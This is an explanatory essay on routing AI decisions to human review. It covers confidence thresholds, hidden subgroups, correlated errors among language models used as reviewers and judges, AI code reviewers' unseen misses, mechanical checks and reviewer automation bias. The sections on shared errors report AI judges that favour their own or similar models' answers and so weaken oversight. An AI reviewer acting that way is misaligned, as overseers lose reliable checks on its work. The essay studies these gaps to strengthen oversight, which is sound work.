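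The firm can afford to have people review 5,000 cases, or 5%. The number of errors that escape depends on how many of the unusual cases are among those 5,000.

| Share of unusual cases sent to people | Unusual errors caught | Routine errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (cases picked at random) | 10 | 5 | 284 |
| 30% | 60 | 5 | 234 |
| 90% | 180 | 4 | 115 |

The example assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. It also assumes that the rule can partly separate unusual cases from routine ones, but can't separate right from wrong answers within either group. A rule that could also separate right from wrong answers would let fewer errors through, because 5,000 reviews are more than enough to cover all 299 errors.

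The 30% rule lets through twice as many errors as the 90% rule, and it leaves 700 unusual cases in the automatic path, each with a one in five chance of being wrong. A manager could miss this difference by looking only at the automation rate, which is 95% in every row, and the accuracy of the automatic path, which barely changes, from 99.70% in the top row to 99.75% and 99.88%.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

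A firm has to know which of its cases are unusual before it can send them to people. Researchers in medical imaging met this problem before language models were in wide use. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a single diagnosis can contain distinct subgroups that nobody has labelled, so a good overall score can hide poor results on one of them. The paper calls this hidden stratification.

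Their most striking case is a model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the drains, which showed that the model scored 0.94 for patients with one and 0.77 for patients without. The model had apparently learned in part to recognise the treatment. Four-fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains, so those cases dominated the overall score, but the patients without drains were in much more danger because nobody had treated them yet.

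A second model, for detecting hip fractures, missed about 12 of 643 fractures. Roughly four of those misses were among the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle, so 6% of the fractures accounted for about a third of the misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups. A team can list them in advance and label the test cases, but it will miss any it hasn't thought of. It can search the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did, but a rare subgroup may have too few errors for anyone to notice. Or it can use software to group similar images, then compare the groups' error rates. For the collapsed lungs, this produced a high-error group in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On X-rays of bones and joints, it hardly separated the known subgroups.

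Later work has not solved the problem. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), tools that detect unfamiliar images are good at catching obvious outliers but worse at catching subtle differences in how an image was taken. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined forecasts of Alzheimer's disease that came with a margin of error. The margins contained the actual outcome at the intended rate for patients overall, but below that rate for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of the 68 combinations tested.

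### Why deferral can help the worst group least

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested deferral on five datasets and found that it tended to help less in the groups where a model did worst than in other groups, although one might expect the model to be least sure of its answers there. In one task, the model judged how two sentences relate to each other. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In another task, predicting hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model deferred more cases.

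This can happen because a model that relies on a shortcut is confident in cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that has learned to associate chest tubes with fluid around the lung may report "no fluid" with high confidence for a patient who has fluid but no tube. A higher confidence threshold removes the less confident answers and keeps that one. Suppose a model gets 60 of the 100 cases in a group right, but only 16 of the 40 it is most confident about. If it answers only those 40, its accuracy in that group drops from 60% to 40%.

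Jones and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy in every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires group labels, which nobody has for a hidden subgroup.

Language models produce a different kind of inequality, in which the same confidence threshold passes more requests in some languages than in others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. These services choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability, and the researchers passed an answer automatically if its probability was at least 0.9. OpenAI's model correctly understood "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English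 request passed. Overall, the model's answers passed for 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones.

In every language, at most 8.2% of the automatic answers were wrong, so the main harm was delay and unnecessary review. People would have had to handle 32% of all Swahili requests even though the model had answered them correctly, compared with 22% in English. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, 29% of the automatic answers in Urdu were wrong despite the threshold.

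### How well a language model's confidence works

A system for digitising handwritten land registers in Bangladesh gives one of the best recent results. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to read index pages. For each field, the system records the lowest probability the model assigned to any piece of text. If this probability is at least 0.99 for every field, a person quickly checks the page. Otherwise, a person reviews it field by field.

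On pages from villages that the model hadn't seen in training, this rule sent 53% to the quick check. Only 19 of those 2,702 pages contained an error, and 97.2% of the wrong pages went to full review. A person still looks at every page, but the result shows that a confidence score can separate correct pages from wrong ones very well. The choice of score mattered a great deal, since the probability of the first piece of text in a field was nearly useless on these pages. The misread digit is often a later one.

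Results again varied around the average, and in 5 of the 15 villages, fewer than 99% of the quick-check pages were correct. Munim and colleagues therefore recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that get only a quick check.

Asking a model how sure it is can work much worse. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the model's stated confidence was so uninformative that no threshold could bring the error among automatic answers down to 10%. Yet by a common measure, it was better calibrated than the trained score. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. A model that was right 81% of the time and gave every answer a score of 81% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a firm choose which answers to review. Stronger models may give more informative confidence scores than this small one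 did.

Some firms let the model decide whether to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions about loans, hotel bookings, films and online comments, and told them how accurate a prediction in each situation was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Switching between these models could therefore change a firm's automation rate and its escaped errors without changing its written policy.

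The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly when they weren't given a figure for it. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but in individual situations it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. When the researchers told the model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason at more length, it made the better choice between answering and escalating 87% of the time, up from 65%. These are older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

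### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Alves and Vermeersch also applied their trained score to six sets of questions that it hadn't seen. With the same threshold, accuracy among the automatic answers fell from 95% to 88%. A new threshold could restore 95%, but the system then answered only 21% of the questions automatically instead of 62%. Choosing that threshold also required correct answers to the new questions, which a firm usually lacks when a new kind of case first arrives.

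The result is similar for legal questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that chatbots were less accurate on newer statutory cases, but their average stated confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. If a firm had accepted every answer with a stated confidence of at least 9 without human review, it would have accepted wrong answers in 6.7% of all cases with ChatGPT, 15% with Perplexity and 31.7% with Meta AI.

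An input can also be hard for a model without looking hard to a person. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The same five models averaged 86% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries.

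If a model's errors vary from one try to the next, a firm can ask each question several times and send it to a person when the answers disagree. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found that this exposed confident errors when no signal requiring less computation did. Repetition may be less useful with the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of the exam questions right on a single try and 97.9% right at least once in four tries, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Asking again would expose these errors only if the wrong answers differed from each other, and Kelly and colleagues don't report whether they did.

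The wording of an answer may not help much in identifying wrong answers either. When OpenAI's models failed a question, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives only 7% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 39% for Anthropic's. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not be a useful warning even from Anthropic's models.

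The exam's error rates shouldn't be read as rates for everyday work, because its designers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The exam matters for routing because the remaining errors are persistent and often come without any sign of doubt.

### Changes over time

A threshold can also stop working when the mix of cases changes, even if the model stays the same. In the example of 100,000 cases, suppose the unusual ones grow from 1% to 3% of the total, perhaps because the firm has entered a new market. The rule still sends people 5,000 cases, including 30% of the unusual ones. Escaped errors then rise from about 234 to about 513, while the automation rate stays at 95% and the model's overall accuracy falls only from 99.7% to 99.3%.

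Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested this with small models on multiple-choice questions (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026). They set a threshold to keep the average error within a limit, then changed the proportions of different kinds of question. The error exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

Separate thresholds for each kind of question and level of difficulty largely solved the problem for two of the three models on one test, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the method either deferred every question or left some groups over the limit. It also needs labelled examples from each group. The researchers left out any group with fewer than 30, and edge cases are the most likely to fall below that number.

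### Rules applied too widely

Instead of using confidence scores, a firm can write a rule such as "short, low-risk texts don't need review". But the rule may exempt cases that its checks could never assess.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) replayed records of 236,532 machine translations that volunteers had approved or edited before publishing them on Wikipedia. Its rule skipped review if a passage was short, came from a low-risk subject area, and passed checks on its terminology and structure. The rule removed another 8.2% of reviews, but volunteers had made a different decision in about 63% of the cases it passed. Their changes included fixes to clumsy phrasing and poor word order, which the checks couldn't detect.

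The true error rate is probably well below 63%, since an editor may polish a translation that was already acceptable. The figure still shows that the rule's author had misjudged what reviewers were doing. A narrower policy for code changes reused earlier decisions on identical changes and passed those that touched only documentation. Its decisions differed from human reviewers' in about 1% of the reviews it avoided. Bindschaedler and colleagues want every such rule to specify which cases it covers, which faults its checks can't find, and how to undo a mistake.

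### Routing by the type and stakes of a case

Supporters of reviewing only the exceptions can answer much of this evidence by pointing out that a routing rule doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence. It can also use the type of case and the harm an error would do, as Meta does when it excludes some code from automatic approval regardless of the Diff Risk Score. If the firm in the example could recognise its 1,000 unusual cases and sent only those to people, about 99 errors would escape, fewer than in any row of the table, with a fifth of the reviews.

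*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a real process. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 cancer patients and decided whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes, and the model got only 3 of 488 wrong. Changes involving a transplant made up 9%, and it got 19 of 68 wrong, a third of all its errors. Whether a transplant begins a new line depends on whether doctors had planned it or gave it after a relapse, and the records often don't show which.

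The researchers then simulated several ways of choosing which patients a clinician should review, aiming to reduce the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5%.

| How the reviewer's cases were chosen | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By type of change and clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| By perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

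Routing by type and precedent needed 28% fewer reviews than routing by confidence. It also sensibly tends to send a person any type of change that clinicians haven't yet ruled on, because such types start with a confidence of 50%. But this was a simulation with few patients and a cheap model, and people would still have had to review almost half of the cases.

However, cases can be routed by type only if the type is visible before the decision. A hospital couldn't have routed patients by the presence of a chest drain until somebody noticed that drains mattered. People may also misjudge which types are hard for a model. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tended to have difficulty with different kinds of question. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, where models often failed.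 A manager who sent people the cases that seem difficult to a person could easily send the wrong ones.

Stakes are usually easier to see than errors. A firm can read the amount on an invoice without knowing whether the model has misread the supplier, so it can follow the cost rule and send the largest invoices to people. Routing by stakes limits the harm undetected errors can do, though it won't find more of them. It offers less protection when a small error affects many people, as Robodebt's did.

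### What would settle the question

A firm could test its own routing rule by having people decide a random sample of all its cases, including those that passed automatically, without seeing the model's answer or the route each case took. It could then calculate the share of the model's wrong answers that the rule had sent to people, overall and for each type of case. Rare types would need extra cases, because a random sample might contain only a few.

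The firm could use the same sample to compare routing by confidence, by type, by both and at random, with the same number of reviews for each. It should repeat the test on later cases, after the model or the mix of customers has changed. If the rule still sends people most of the wrong answers, including those of rare types, the case for reviewing only the exceptions is strong. If it does so on average but not for some types, people should review cases of those types whatever the model's confidence.

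Somebody also has to read the wrong answers in the sample and look for what they have in common, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, because a breakdown by type leaves out any type nobody has named.

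## Whether a second automated check catches what the first missed

Wrong answers that stay in the automatic path will escape unless something else stops them. A firm can add a second automated check for much less than the cost of a reviewer, but the second check often does worse on the cases the first one missed than on other bad cases, because a case that is hard for one check tends to be hard for the next. If each check misses 10% of bad cases, only 1% get past both when the second does as well on the first's misses as on other bad cases. When it does worse, more than 1% get past.

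### The arithmetic of two checks

The share of bad cases that both checks miss depends on each check's miss rate and on how far their misses coincide:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and their product is the share that both checks would miss if their misses were independent. The correlation between the misses is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checks miss exactly the same cases. Each square root is the standard deviation of one check's results, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. For a check that misses 10%, it is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3.

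If two checks each miss 10% of bad cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, then 6.4% of bad cases get past both (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3). The table shows the results for 1,000 bad cases, of which the first check misses 100.

| Correlation between misses | Cases both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63% |
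| 0.6 | 64 | 36% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The last column shows the benefit of adding the second check. A firm can't calculate this benefit from the second check's overall miss rate, which is 10% in every row.

Two checks together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. If one misses 10% of bad cases and the other 5%, they jointly miss 0.5% when their misses are independent and 5% at worst. A second check that fails in different ways from the first can still be the worse choice if it misses more cases overall. If a firm replaced the second check in the 0.6 row with one that has a correlation of only 0.3 with the first but misses 30% of bad cases, the joint miss rate would rise from 6.4% to 7.1%.

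### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

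The 60% leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not a value of ρ. It still matters for review, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to flag it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when models judged written answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher, 51% to 41%, on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

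Both papers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, but the trend gives reason to doubt that better models will make AI review more independent.

A model can also be a poor judge of its own work. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models acting as judges were biased towards their own answers. This bias is a concern wherever one model both writes and reviews, as Claude does for the Claude Code team.

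Using a reviewer model from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired 15 models and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. In the main test, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal state. The correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

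The benefit was so small because lowering the correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, while the models' own error rates determine the first. Individual pairs differed far more than the averages did, with joint miss rates from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would learn more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

### Adding more models

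A panel of many models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With k = 9, the judges are worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

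The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of these items were ones people disagreed on too.

A firm could instead pass a case only if all nine judges on the panel agree. In Kohli's data, they agreed on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong, an error rate of 9% compared with 28% for the best judge. People would have to review the other 681 items.

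When any one check can stop a case, an error escapes only if every check misses it. A firm can't calculate how often that happens from the correlations between pairs of checks. Suppose there are four equally common types of error, A, B, C and D, and three checks that each miss two of them. If the first check misses A and B, the second A and C, and the third A and D, all type A errors escape, which is a quarter of the total. If the third check instead misses B and C, no errors escape. The correlation between each pair of checks is zero in both cases.

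| | First check misses | Second check misses | Third check misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement 1 | A and B | A and C | B and C | nothing |
| Arrangement 2 | A and B | A and C | A and D | A (25% of errors) |

In both arrangements, each check misses half the errors and any two checks have a quarter of the errors as shared misses, so misses are uncorrelated between any two checks. But the first arrangement catches every error, while the second lets a quarter through.

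Real models seem to have some weaknesses like type A. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few shared failures, and the models were solving problems rather than reviewing answers. Chen also found that combining models of similar quality that fail on different questions works better than asking one model repeatedly.

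### One developer's log

A different model can find many bugs that Claude misses, judging by a log kept by paddo, the developer who commented on the Claude Code team's process. After Claude reviews a change, paddo has Codex, Grok or Gemini review it too, and Claude then checks their findings against the code. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, these models did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Forty-five of those reviews found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. In one case, Codex and Grok separately found that the software would count a refund twice if the payment service timed out.

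The developer calls the log "a signal, not a benchmark" and gives several reasons for caution. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new rather than missed. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. A small model extracted the counts from the review reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

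The 51 reviews also overlap heavily, since the serious bugs came from only about ten changes. The log doesn't include a second review by Claude, so some of the benefit may have come from reviewing twice rather than from using a different model.

In a separate test, paddo had models redo real changes and ran the original tests on the results. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. This is better evidence that some mistakes are specific to a model and recur when it tries again. On another change, no model from any company passed. A second model may not help with such cases, and the log can't show how common they are because it records only the bugs that some reviewer found.

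### Few false alarms, unknown misses

An AI reviewer can look excellent to its users while missing most of the bugs. Users quickly learn whether the comments it posts are right, but they usually learn about a missed bug much later, if at all.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI accepted "modestly reduced recall", meaning some missed errors, to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Their reviewer should therefore post a finding only when the expected benefit of a correct one outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

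To illustrate what users can and can't see, suppose a team tries the same reviewer at two settings on code that contains 1,000 bugs.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Findings posted | 200 | 1,200 |
| Correct findings | 199 | 800 |
| False alarms | 1 | 400 |
| Share of findings that are wrong | 0.5% | 33% |
| Bugs missed | 801 | 200 |

Developers would probably prefer the strict setting, even though it misses four times as many bugs. They might be right if 400 false alarms would make them ignore the reviewer altogether.

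Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its engineers mark less than 1% of its Code Review tool's findings as incorrect. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses. It may also understate how many findings are wrong, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company uses ratings of posted comments to tune the tool, but those ratings don't cover bugs the tool missed.

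None of this shows that Anthropic's reviewer misses many errors. According to O'Reilly, the technology publisher, Anthropic aimed for high recall. Anthropic says the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. The reviewer's miss rate can't be calculated from either fact.

OpenAI tried to measure recall by testing how many issues the newer AI reviewer found among those that an earlier one had raised and people had confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test includes only issues people had already identified. It therefore favours the kinds of bug that OpenAI's reviewers can already detect.

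In the same test, the reviewer found known issues more often in code written by people than in code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Shared blind spots between Codex and the reviewer would explain this, though the two sets of code may also have differed in difficulty.

In everyday use, authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of its comments on human ones. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's code. But the rates only cover comments the reviewer posted, so they can't show whether it misses the same errors as Codex.

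The right balance also depends on what happens when the reviewer finds nothing. A person who reads the change afterward may still catch a missed bug, but if the change merges automatically, the bug escapes. In March, Anthropic's tool left approval to people, but a team can now let Claude approve some changes. A team that does this should accept more false alarms than before, because each missed bug is now more likely to do harm.

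### What mechanical checks cover

Mechanical checks, such as tests, format rules and proof checkers, are much more reliable than AI reviewers on the properties they test, but they give no information about anything else. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) reports on a prototype that Microsoft engineers built to turn industrial shift logs into structured summaries. Every output was valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but none met the data contract, which required certain sections to be present and filled in. Some sections were empty, so the next crew could have taken a blank list of pending tasks to mean there was nothing to do.

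The engineers then had ordinary software copy facts such as times and severity levels directly from the log, and used the model only where a field needed interpretation. After further fixes, all the summaries met the contract. They tested the system on 15 synthetic logs, so real logs may reveal other problems. Checking that a section has content is a better test than checking that the file is valid JSON, but a summary can meet the contract and still be wrong, for example if the model misclassifies an event.

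A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a proof follows from its stated assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about the points where a particular function equals zero. The source ordered these points by distance from the origin, but the Lean translation assumed that their horizontal coordinates increased from each point to the next, which is impossible for this function. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so the proof passed Lean's check. Every AI judge the researchers tried also accepted the translation as faithful.

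Another mechanical check found the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The proof still worked, which showed that it didn't depend on the conclusion. The researchers also used a numerical check, which puts sample values into a formula and compares the two sides.

The combination of AI and mechanical checks missed fewer wrong statements than a single AI judge. On the researchers' own set of 289 wrong statements, GPT-5.5 alone accepted 28 (9.7%) and the combination accepted 5 (1.7%). On another set of 204, GPT-5.5 alone accepted 26 and the combination accepted 14. Some of the improvement must have come from an extra AI check, in which one model translated the formal statement back into English and another compared the translation with the original.

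The combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements in the researchers' own set, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. The AI checks probably caused most of these false alarms. On a third set, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the dataset's creators had labelled correct, and experts found defects in all 41. The AI checks flagged 50 such statements, and 25 were false alarms.

A mechanical check is a promising complement to an AI reviewer. A calculation is no more likely to accept a false formula that reads well, so its misses should overlap less with the reviewer's. But it helps only with properties that can be stated precisely enough to test. The numerical check can't handle many infinite sums, and it may miss an error that appears only at points it didn't sample.

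### A fault that passed every layer

Several different kinds of check can miss the same fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes an example in Claude Code, which normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning so that Claude can refer to it later. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and users complained.

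The change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, and fixed it on 10 April.

These layers didn't all use the same model, and some used none. They seem to have missed the bug because they all lacked the same information. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it involved several systems interacting. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version.

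Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the change, this time with all the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A stronger model with more context can catch something that every earlier layer missed, although this was a single fault and the investigators already knew which change to examine. Anthropic responded by letting its reviewer read additional code repositories, which may have been more useful for this fault than adding another reviewer with the same restricted view.

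A second fault that month got through for a similar reason. After weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to keep its answers short. When it later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop. The original tests had not covered the abilities that the instruction harmed.

### Measuring joint misses on past incidents

The best evidence would come from running each check on real faults and counting how many they all miss. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, has done part of this. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that the company took pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them as if for the first time. The engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in about 22% of them.

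Those pull requests had all passed code review, so Codex would have failed to help with about 78% of the faults that the earlier review missed. If that review had missed 20% of all dangerous faults (an invented figure), adding Codex would have lowered the joint miss rate to 15.6%. That reduction may well justify adding the check, but 15.6% is far above the 4% that would escape if Codex also missed 20% and the misses were independent.

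The numbers imply only about 50 incidents, so the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 35%. The engineers also judged with hindsight, and OpenAI published the result to promote its product. Still, the result is close to Clinton's estimate that Anthropic's current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

A firm can't calculate the full joint miss rate from past incidents alone, because they include only faults that got past the existing checks. It would also need the faults that each check caught before release. It could then run every check on the original version of each change, with only the information available at the time, and mix in harmless changes to count false alarms. If the fixes are public, it should use faults too recent to be in the model's training data.

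For each pair of checks, the firm should report how many faults both caught, how many only one caught and how many neither caught, with separate counts for serious faults. The checks should include a second run of the same model, a model from another company and a mechanical test, so the firm can compare what each adds. If the new check catches most of the serious faults that the first missed, the firm has good reason to let it replace some human review. If it catches only a fifth of them, as Codex did at Datadog, the firm should keep the check but plan for most of those faults to escape.

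## Whether the remaining reviewers catch rare errors

Even when a routing rule sends a wrong answer to a reviewer, the error escapes if the reviewer misses it. In the invoice example, reviewers were assumed to miss a fifth of the wrong invoices they saw. The share that real reviewers miss depends on how often errors appear, whether the software has already suggested an answer, and how much practice the reviewers still get.

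### People miss more when there is less to find

Most of the evidence on rarity comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a scanned bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task used by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

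Trained people also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article about an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that readers missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common. The difficulty of the cancers can't explain the gap, although readers may also take more care when they know somebody is testing them.

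People seem to miss a kind of target more often the rarer it is. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

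Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. A common explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up searching sooner. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) set out to test this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In some experiments, people may have missed targets because they had got into the habit of pressing the "nothing here" key.

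These searches take seconds and the target is visible on the screen, whereas a code reviewer may spend an hour on a change whose fault is a missing line. The effect probably runs in the same direction for code and invoices, but the fourfold figure is not a reliable estimate of its size there.

### Following the machine's suggestion

Reviewers usually see the machine's answer alongside the case. Automation bias, the tendency to trust such answers too much, can lead them to accept a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

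In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Much of that work involved cockpits and control rooms, but recent medical experiments have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI advice. Correct advice raised the chance of a right decision "by a factor of ten", which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

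*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports an experiment that is more relevant to rare errors. Doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, then answered again after seeing a language model's response. When that response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The confidence interval for this effect runs from about 6 to nearly 6,000 on the odds scale, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

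Deference is hard to spot in ordinary records. A reviewer who accepted the machine's answer on all 1,000 invoices in the earlier example would be right on 960 but catch none of the 40 errors.

### Skills that go unused

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator then has to step in when something unusual happens. This takes more skill than the routine work did, but the operator gets less practice because the machine now does the routine work.

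The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

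This wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The two patient groups differed in sex and in how many were sedated, and the statistical adjustment may not have removed every difference. The paper also doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so most of the growths that doctors missed may have been less serious.

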